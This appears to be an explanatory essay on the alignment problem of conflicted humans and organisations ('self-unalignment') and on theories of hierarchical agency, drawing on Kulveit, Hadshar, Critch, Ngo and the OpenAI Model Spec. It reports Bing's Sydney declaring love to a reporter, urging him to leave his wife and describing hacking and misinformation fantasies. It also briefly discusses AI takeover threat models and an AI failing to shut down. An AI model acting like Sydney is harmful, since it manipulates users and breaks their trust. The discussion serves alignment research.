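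Kulveit and Hadshar have a different objection to bargaining. Giving every part more computing power to reach a better deal raises Kulveit's 2018 question of whether the balance between the parts would survive, and it is not clear that it should. They accept that a good enough specification of the bargaining process might solve all this, but they think writing that specification is the hard part of the original problem.

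### Copying the whole person

The AI can also learn a model of everything, including the parts, Σ, and the person's beliefs. Kulveit and Hadshar think large language models do something similar, and that this happens by default when developers ignore the problem.

It is often unclear what the AI should do with its model of the person. They assume it will usually give the whole model more computing power. What was easy to represent may have shaped the model from the start, and its parts may again scale unequally. The result could then depend more on how the system develops than on what the person originally wanted.

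This matters most for iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). In February 2025, Kulveit recalled discussing it many years earlier with Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind IDA. His impression was that they had an important disagreement about self-unalignment. Kulveit's intuition is that an incoherent bundle of conflicting values put through a process like IDA can end up almost anywhere, including somewhere very bad.

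He compared this to arguing with a clever moral philosopher, who might lead someone step by step from his own values to the conclusion that seagulls should peck out his eyes. He expected AIs to be better at this than any philosopher. But he noted that existing AIs already extrapolate people's values a great deal, with results that "sometimes seem surprisingly sane". He thought people might get lucky, or morality might converge more than he expected.

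Neither side has tested its view on a conflicted person. Kulveit offers an intuition about where the process could lead but doesn't estimate how often it would go wrong.

### Wanting to want

People also have preferences about their preferences, called meta-preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish he didn't. An AI could use such wishes to decide which part of the person should win.

Kulveit and Hadshar reply that this moves the conflict up a level. A person's wants and meta-preferences can settle into several self-supporting combinations. For example, Marek might end up working hard or working little, and be glad of it either way. Kulveit and Hadshar suspect that people have many such stable combinations, possibly infinitely many.

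Charlie Steiner, who favours using meta-preferences, replied in the comments that he accepted this. He thought that plenty of the stable points were good, and that any process claiming to find a unique one must favour it somewhere. In his view, people only have to build a reasoning process that is trustworthy by their own standards. Kulveit replied that he was less worried about the number of stable points than about setting up a process that nobody understands. He would trust humans who deliberated in isolation for thousands of years, but not a series of increasingly powerful language models that deliberated for as long and decided how to train their successors. Steiner answered "Fair enough", so the two seem to agree that the process has to be trustworthy, but this leaves open how anyone would establish that it is.

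Kulveit and Hadshar like the idea of solving the problem through long human deliberation, but an AI that could reliably arrange this without interfering would already have to be largely aligned. Carroll thought meta-preferences could work "most of the way" and were more practical than long deliberation, but he expected them to eventually run into the same conceptual limits as ordinary preferences.

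### Votes, bets and markets

Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Kulveit and Hadshar think it is clearly relevant but doubt that it contains a full solution. The work they know of usually assumes that everyone has the same model of the world, and it leaves out bounded rationality and changes in preferences.

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two parties, such as two nations or a couple, who agree on how a jointly owned machine should act. The economist John Harsanyi had shown that if the parties have the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal machine maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Critch proves that if their beliefs differ, the machine must multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that party gave to what the machine has observed.

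People who disagree can both expect to gain from a bet. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever is right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the bet before they know the colour, but a robot that puts fixed weights on their preferences can't give both of them an expected 27.

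The weights can shift quickly. Suppose five things happen, and Marek's ambition had given each a probability of 0.8, while his wish for company had given each 0.4. If the two started with equal weights, the ratio between them is now (0.8/0.4)⁵, or 32 to 1, and ambition has about 97% of their combined weight.

Kulveit and Hadshar call this a partial but "somewhat cruel" solution, because a part can lose influence for being bad at prediction. A part with limited computing power has to divide it between working out what it values and modelling the world. Parts with values that are easy to compute have more left for prediction, so simple values would tend to gain weight over complicated ones.

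This objection doesn't apply to their own toy model, in which all the parts share one model of the world. Such parts give every observation the same probability, so by Critch's theorem their weights never change. The objection applies only if the parts have their own beliefs, which is plausible in the 2018 model because its parts sit among different layers of the brain's predictions. It also matters that Alice and Bob agreed to the bet, since it isn't known whether the parts of a mind would.

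Critch doesn't present Pareto optimality as sufficient, and he notes that a machine that serves one party and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal. He also suggests that if a person's mind shifted weight between outlooks in this way, the shift might feel to them like discovering the answer to a moral question.

Markets have a similar bias towards simple values. Kulveit and Hadshar suggest that computation is the natural currency for trade between parts, so values that take less computation may get a larger share, or complicated values may come under pressure to become simpler. If judging a meal takes one unit of computation and judging a friendship takes ten, a part that cares about food can assess ten times as many options as a part that cares about friendship with the same computation. Markets alone also can't stop participants from colluding, which is why working markets usually have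 rules and regulators. Kulveit and Hadshar still expect markets to be part of the solution.

### Leaving the problem to the AI

Kulveit and Hadshar think one existing proposal, Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which follows people's idealised wishes, at least aims at the right problem. They object that it is far from an engineering specification. They write that much of the self-unalignment problem could be restated as asking what CEV means in terms of training objectives, loss functions and code.

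Carroll and colleagues class CEV among objectives that judge everything by one privileged reward function. They see nothing wrong with this if the function leads to good behaviour, but someone has to make the moral choice of which function to privilege. Even then, the AI may lead the person away from the chosen function. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that privileges the ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there.

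Kulveit and Hadshar argue against leaving such choices to a future AI on the assumption that an aligned AI will know how to handle inner conflict. They call this a "shell game", because whether the AI is aligned depends on how it handles the conflict. They add that fairly powerful systems already have to deal with conflicted people, so the problem can't wait for more capable systems.

Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, pointed to an argument for solving only part of the problem at first. On this view, the first very advanced AI should carry out only the least dangerous plan that stops later AIs from destroying the world, so it wouldn't need a full account of what people want. Someone else objected that such a plan would probably fail to shut down in time or provoke everyone it overruled.

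A commenter replying to Kulveit's 2025 comment made a simpler case for postponing the problem. If AIs follow instructions, the commenter argued, people can order them not to extrapolate values to conclusions that involve torture or death, so the problem threatens plans like CEV but not safety in general. This would deal with the seagull example but would not help the man who asked to be more productive, because his assistant did follow his instruction.

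## 2022 to 2026: which level to align to, and the step to hierarchical agency

Even if an AI follows instructions, someone has to decide whose instructions it should follow, and a company can have conflicting goals just as a person can. *The self-unalignment problem* illustrates this with Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In a conversation with a New York Times reporter in February 2023, Sydney described fantasies of hacking and spreading misinformation, told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

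Kulveit and Hadshar argue that whether this was misalignment depends on what Sydney should be aligned to, though most people saw it as a clear case. The reporter presumably wanted to stay married, and by that standard Sydney did badly. But he probably also wanted a shocking story that his colleagues would remember, which Sydney gave him. A commenter went further, pointing out that Sydney did what the reporter asked, since he had brought up Jung's idea of a hidden "shadow" self and asked the chatbot to play along.

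Microsoft's wishes are also hard to satisfy. Kulveit and Hadshar suppose that it gave the chatbot three instructions: do nothing illegal or offensive, help the user, and be engaging. A declaration of love is engaging and isn't clearly offensive. The instruction to help the user in effect makes the user a second principal, whose wishes may clash with Microsoft's. Within Microsoft, one part probably wanted the attention, another worried about bad press, and another cared only about shareholder value.

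Kulveit and Hadshar conclude that if developers have no explicit idea of how an AI handles a divided principal, the result can be almost anything. They don't claim that Sydney was clever and well aligned. The example supports their conclusion, but it isn't evidence of what Sydney was aiming at. If the chatbot had politely changed the subject, one could have called that aligned too, with the reporter's interest in his marriage and Microsoft's interest in avoiding bad press. When opposite responses each fit some target, the fit proves very little unless someone named the target beforehand.

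### How OpenAI ranks its principals

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, does name targets beforehand. It gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules, such as those against contributing to catastrophic harm, rank highest, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system rules come next, followed by instructions from developers who build products on the models, instructions from users, and finally guidelines that a user can override through context alone. If the developer of a homework app tells the model not to write essays and a pupil asks for one, the model should follow the developer's instruction.

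This ranking settles conflicts between principals. Within a single level, a later message overrides an earlier one that it contradicts. Suppose Marek tells his assistant at six not to help him work after eight, then asks for help with a report at nine. By that rule alone, the assistant would help. OpenAI also wants its models to consider the intent behind instructions and ask clarifying questions where appropriate, so the assistant might check with him, but the answer would come from whichever part of him is in charge at nine.

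The same problem arises when the developer is a company. Its message has the same authority whether the lawyers or the marketing department wrote it, so the departments have to settle their differences before sending it.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company doesn't align its models directly with humanity as a whole. Benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, but it doesn't want models to pursue that goal autonomously. If OpenAI trained them to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. OpenAI does rule out some targets within the company. It commits to optimising answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good, so a department that mainly wanted attention would not get its way. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but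 none of the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concerns the ranking.

### From one mind to companies and states

The toy model of Marek's mind can also describe a company such as Microsoft, with departments as the parts and a board meeting as the aggregation mechanism Σ, or a state, with citizens as the parts and an election as Σ. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group had already generalised in this way in its 2022 announcement, which mentions companies and their employees, social movements and their followers, and countries and their politicians. The whole need not be powerful; Kulveit later gave the example of a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which has some agency but not much.

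Game theory has precise concepts for agents on the same level, such as two companies that threaten each other or cooperate. The announcement calls this "horizontal" and proposes developing a "vertical game theory" of wholes and their parts. It would cover, for example, a conflict between a company and one of its teams over the loyalty of the team's members.

The announcement also mentions a group that turns its followers into cultists, which it describes as a superagent that modifies and exploits its members, making them less "agenty" and itself more so. If we measured alignment by how closely the members' utility functions match the group's, the cult would count as a success. Suppose that when Clara joins, she rates an evening with friends at 8 and an evening recruiting for the group at 2. A year later she rates friends at 0 and recruiting at 10, exactly as the group does, and she approves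 of how she spends her time.

By Kulveit's test, a system is an agent if describing it in terms of beliefs and desires is short and useful. This suggests that Clara has lost agency to the group. When she joined, predicting her evenings required knowing what she wanted. Now knowing what the group wants is enough, and her own goals add nothing to the prediction. Describing the group as an agent has become more useful because the description covers her too. The announcement gives no way to measure this loss, and measuring it would not show when it is wrong. Someone who joins a monastery may also give up much of her agency to a group, willingly and with good reason.

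### What the theory would have to do

*Hierarchical Agency* sets three requirements for a theory of hierarchical agency. The theory should use the same type of object at every level, so that a company and an employee are both agents in the same mathematical sense. It should be expressive enough for real situations, including conflicts between levels and wholes that gain agency at the expense of their parts. Its objects should also represent intentionality, meaning something like beliefs and goals. Kulveit wants the theory to allow beliefs that differ between levels and goals that concern other levels, such as a corporation wanting its employees to be more loyal.

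Social choice theory derives a collective preference from individual ones, not the reverse, and the result may not be a preference in the same sense. Suppose a board's three directors rank three plans in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the board has no consistent ranking even though each director does. Kulveit's own example of a mismatch is a theory in which agents vote and the outcome is a contract, which isn't an agent.

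In models of markets, traders move prices and prices change what traders do. But according to the announcement, these models allow too narrow a range of interactions. A falling price can make a trader sell, but it can't make her loyal to the market.

Cartesian frames, which the mathematician Scott Garrabrant developed, come closer. A frame is a table with an agent's options as rows, its environment's options as columns and the resulting world state in each cell. Kulveit thinks frames suit actions better than beliefs or goals. The table shows what an agent can bring about but not what it wants.

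He finds active inference more promising because it expresses beliefs and goals as roughly the same type of thing. In the versions closest to neuroscience, predictions and control also flow both ways between layers, as they might between a company and its staff.

One reader of the 2022 announcement thought that much of this work already existed in organisational economics, which has a lot of game theory about companies and their employees, managers and contractors. The reader added that simple solutions had been hard to find there. The announcement acknowledges partial answers in economics, sociology, political science and evolutionary biology, so it claims only that nobody has a formalism for relations between levels that is as good as game theory.

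### How the earlier texts connect

Kulveit himself connects hierarchical agency to self-unalignment. In the 2023 essay, he describes a theory of hierarchical agency as a promising research direction and mentions that he was already working on it. In the 2024 conversation, he gives self-unalignment as an example of a problem that a good formalism might help with. The 2022 announcement had already presented the two as separate projects, so neither idea simply grew out of the other.

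The connection with the 2018 text is looser. Kulveit doesn't name it in the 2024 conversation, but he again describes the human mind as an agent with agents inside it. He says some people have an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motives, while he tries to get his own desires to "trust the whole". Readers may infer that his theory of the mind led to his theory of groups, especially as he looks to active inference for both, but he doesn't say so in the conversation.

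Kulveit applies the same picture to AI. Training might produce one part of a model that tracks helpfulness and another that tracks harmlessness, and the model might then help prepare the data for its own further training. He wants a theory that explains what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts, or for values to change fairly.

A commenter asked why this needs mathematics, since economists and psychologists use formulas for parts of a complex system but seldom for the whole. Kulveit replied that a mathematical specification should hold up better than a verbal one as intelligence increases. He compared a training objective that minimises the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, with one that instructs a model in English to make what it reads less surprising. The English version depends on how the model represents "surprising", and he expects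 heavy training to distort that representation. He thinks such instructions work with current methods because those methods change models relatively little. If he is right, an instruction to "treat all parts of this person fairly" could fail in the same way.

### Whether one theory can fit every scale

Another commenter warned against any framework in which agents and their parts follow the same rules. In physics, behaviour can change completely between microscopic and macroscopic scales. In cellular automata, which are grids of cells that follow simple rules, the large patterns are hard to predict from the cells.

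This objection is strong against a theory in which companies behave like people, but Kulveit requires less than that. Game theorists call both a person and a state a "player" without assuming that the two behave alike, and a theory of hierarchical agency could use "agent" the same way. Still, a definition loose enough to cover a brain circuit, a person and a government may yield few predictions about any of them. A later commenter added that companies and mobs constantly form and dissolve, so the theory would need to allow for a changing population of agents from the start.

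### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach of the 2022 announcement. That approach starts from the idea that an alignment problem arises wherever two systems with different goals meet, for instance between developers and their AI or between governments and AI companies. Researchers usually study only one of these boundaries, but Kulveit's group expects the problems to interact strongly. For example, an AI that is good at modelling and persuading people would also affect politics.

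In a comment, Yudkowsky said the boundary between developers and a single AI was far harder and more lethal than any other, and different in kind. For example, he saw nothing in common between stopping an employee from selling a lab's code and having the technical skill to build a very capable AI that doesn't destroy the world. He thought people were turning to problems that looked less unsolvable, then drawing neat diagrams to connect them with the hard one.

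Kulveit traced the disagreement to whether change would be continuous. As he understood it, Yudkowsky imagined a sharp boundary between AIs too weak to help with alignment and AIs strong enough to kill everyone. Kulveit expected mostly gradual change, with politics and daily life becoming strange well before any system could take over. He thought the most powerful AI would still be much weaker than the rest of the world, which would fight back, so people would need to align a whole ecosystem of AIs and institutions. He thought good mathematics would help with this, much as it had helped the theory of nuclear deterrence. He admitted that he would be much more pessimistic about his own work if he shared Yudkowsky's assumptions.

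Two people doubted that continuity was the real disagreement. One thought Kulveit had combined three separate claims: that models which behave very differently are far apart, that AI will advance slowly, and that some models will be safe but still useful for alignment research. The other had reacted much as Yudkowsky did and didn't think continuity was decisive. Kulveit replied by listing further questions, such as whether existing institutions would move important parts of their thinking to AI.

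Yudkowsky may be right that a theory of wholes and parts won't help anyone make an AI pursue a chosen aim. Even then, someone would still have to decide which aim to choose for a person like Marek or a company like Microsoft. But the choice hardly matters if nobody can make an AI pursue the chosen aim, which is a good argument for giving Yudkowsky's problem priority.

### Attempts at a theory

A review comment under Kulveit's 2024 post, apparently by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, offers a toy model of when a group has collective intent. A decision shows intent if some belief and some utility function would make it the single best option. Suppose two players can each choose heads, tails or a coin flip, and both flip. Each may have intent individually, because flipping is the best option for a player who wants to match the other but believes that the other will counter any definite choice.

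The pair has no collective intent. Two coin flips produce each of the four combinations a quarter of the time, so on average the pair gets the average value of the four. Whatever the pair wanted, it could do at least as well by choosing the best combination outright. If both players choose heads, the pair does have collective intent, because a pair that valued two heads most would choose that.

The comment calls this model extremely simplistic. The model also makes it easy to attribute a preference to Eva. When both parts of her mind defect, they make a definite choice, so an observer can conclude that she wants mutual defection. The comment suggests that a suitable answer might let researchers treat people as single agents. Eva's case shows that such an answer would have to do more than find a utility function that fits.

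*Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024), with Kulveit as last author, uses active inference to describe agents that minimise free energy, the gap between what they believe will happen and what they prefer. The agents can have limited rationality and mistaken models of the world. To study cooperation, the paper compares the equilibria of these agents with the outcome if they minimised free energy jointly. The two parts of Eva's mind, for example, do worse separately than they would jointly. This is closer to horizontal than to vertical game theory, because the joint minimum serves as a standard for the group without making the group an agent.

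Active-inference agents choose plans by their expected free energy, a forecast of how far the results will depart from what the agents prefer and how much they will learn. In simulations of repeated games with two and three players, these agents did not necessarily minimize this quantity for the group as a whole. Active-inference agents therefore don't automatically form a larger active-inference agent, and a theory with the same type of object at every level has to explain when they do.

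Separate agents can also do worse than a joint one in practice. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) found that AI agents that each served one user produced worse group outcomes than a single agent serving everyone in all four of its simulated settings. Some changes to the teams closed the gap, and the comparison was not designed to test Kulveit's claim.

*A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics* (2026) defines a free energy for the whole system in terms of its coalitions. It uses the Harsanyi dividend, which measures what a coalition adds beyond its smaller groups. If one agent achieves 2 alone, another achieves 3 and together they achieve 7, the dividend is 2. A positive dividend means cooperation lowers the collective free energy, and a negative one means the members hinder each other. The dividend could help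 distinguish a functioning whole from a mere collection, but the definitions give a coalition an energy and no beliefs of its own, so a coalition probably would not count as an agent in Kulveit's sense.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, sketched a related approach in March 2025 that he calls coalitional agency. He starts from Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities, which he finds too rigid. If two departments share a budget and each values each extra euro as much as the last, the department with the greater weight gets everything. If the weights are equal, every split scores the same, so the coalition has no way to value fairness between them. A critic replied that the sum does produce a split if each extra euro matters less than the last. Ngo agreed but pointed out that the departments would still gain by exaggerating their needs. He wants coalitions to use procedures that each member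 does best by following, such as having one person cut a cake and the other choose a piece.

Ngo also starts from active inference, where the usual way to combine conflicting predictions is to average them, weighted by confidence. A part of the mind could then gain influence by overstating its confidence. He suggests that the parts instead bet on predictions in a market, bid for the right to carry out plans, and vote on values. The market's prices would act as the beliefs of the whole and the result of the vote as its goals, so the whole would again look like an agent. He hopes that both starting points lead to the same procedure but has not shown that they do. Kulveit and Hadshar's worry that markets favour values that take little computation would also apply here.

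In a comment under Kulveit's post, Ngo explained that he prefers "coalitional" to "hierarchical" because a theory with three layers that do three different things is hierarchical but doesn't apply at every scale. Coalitions usually divide into smaller coalitions, as when an alliance divides into countries and then provinces. The disagreement is mostly about the name, since Kulveit's requirement of one type of object at every level would also exclude the three-layer theory.
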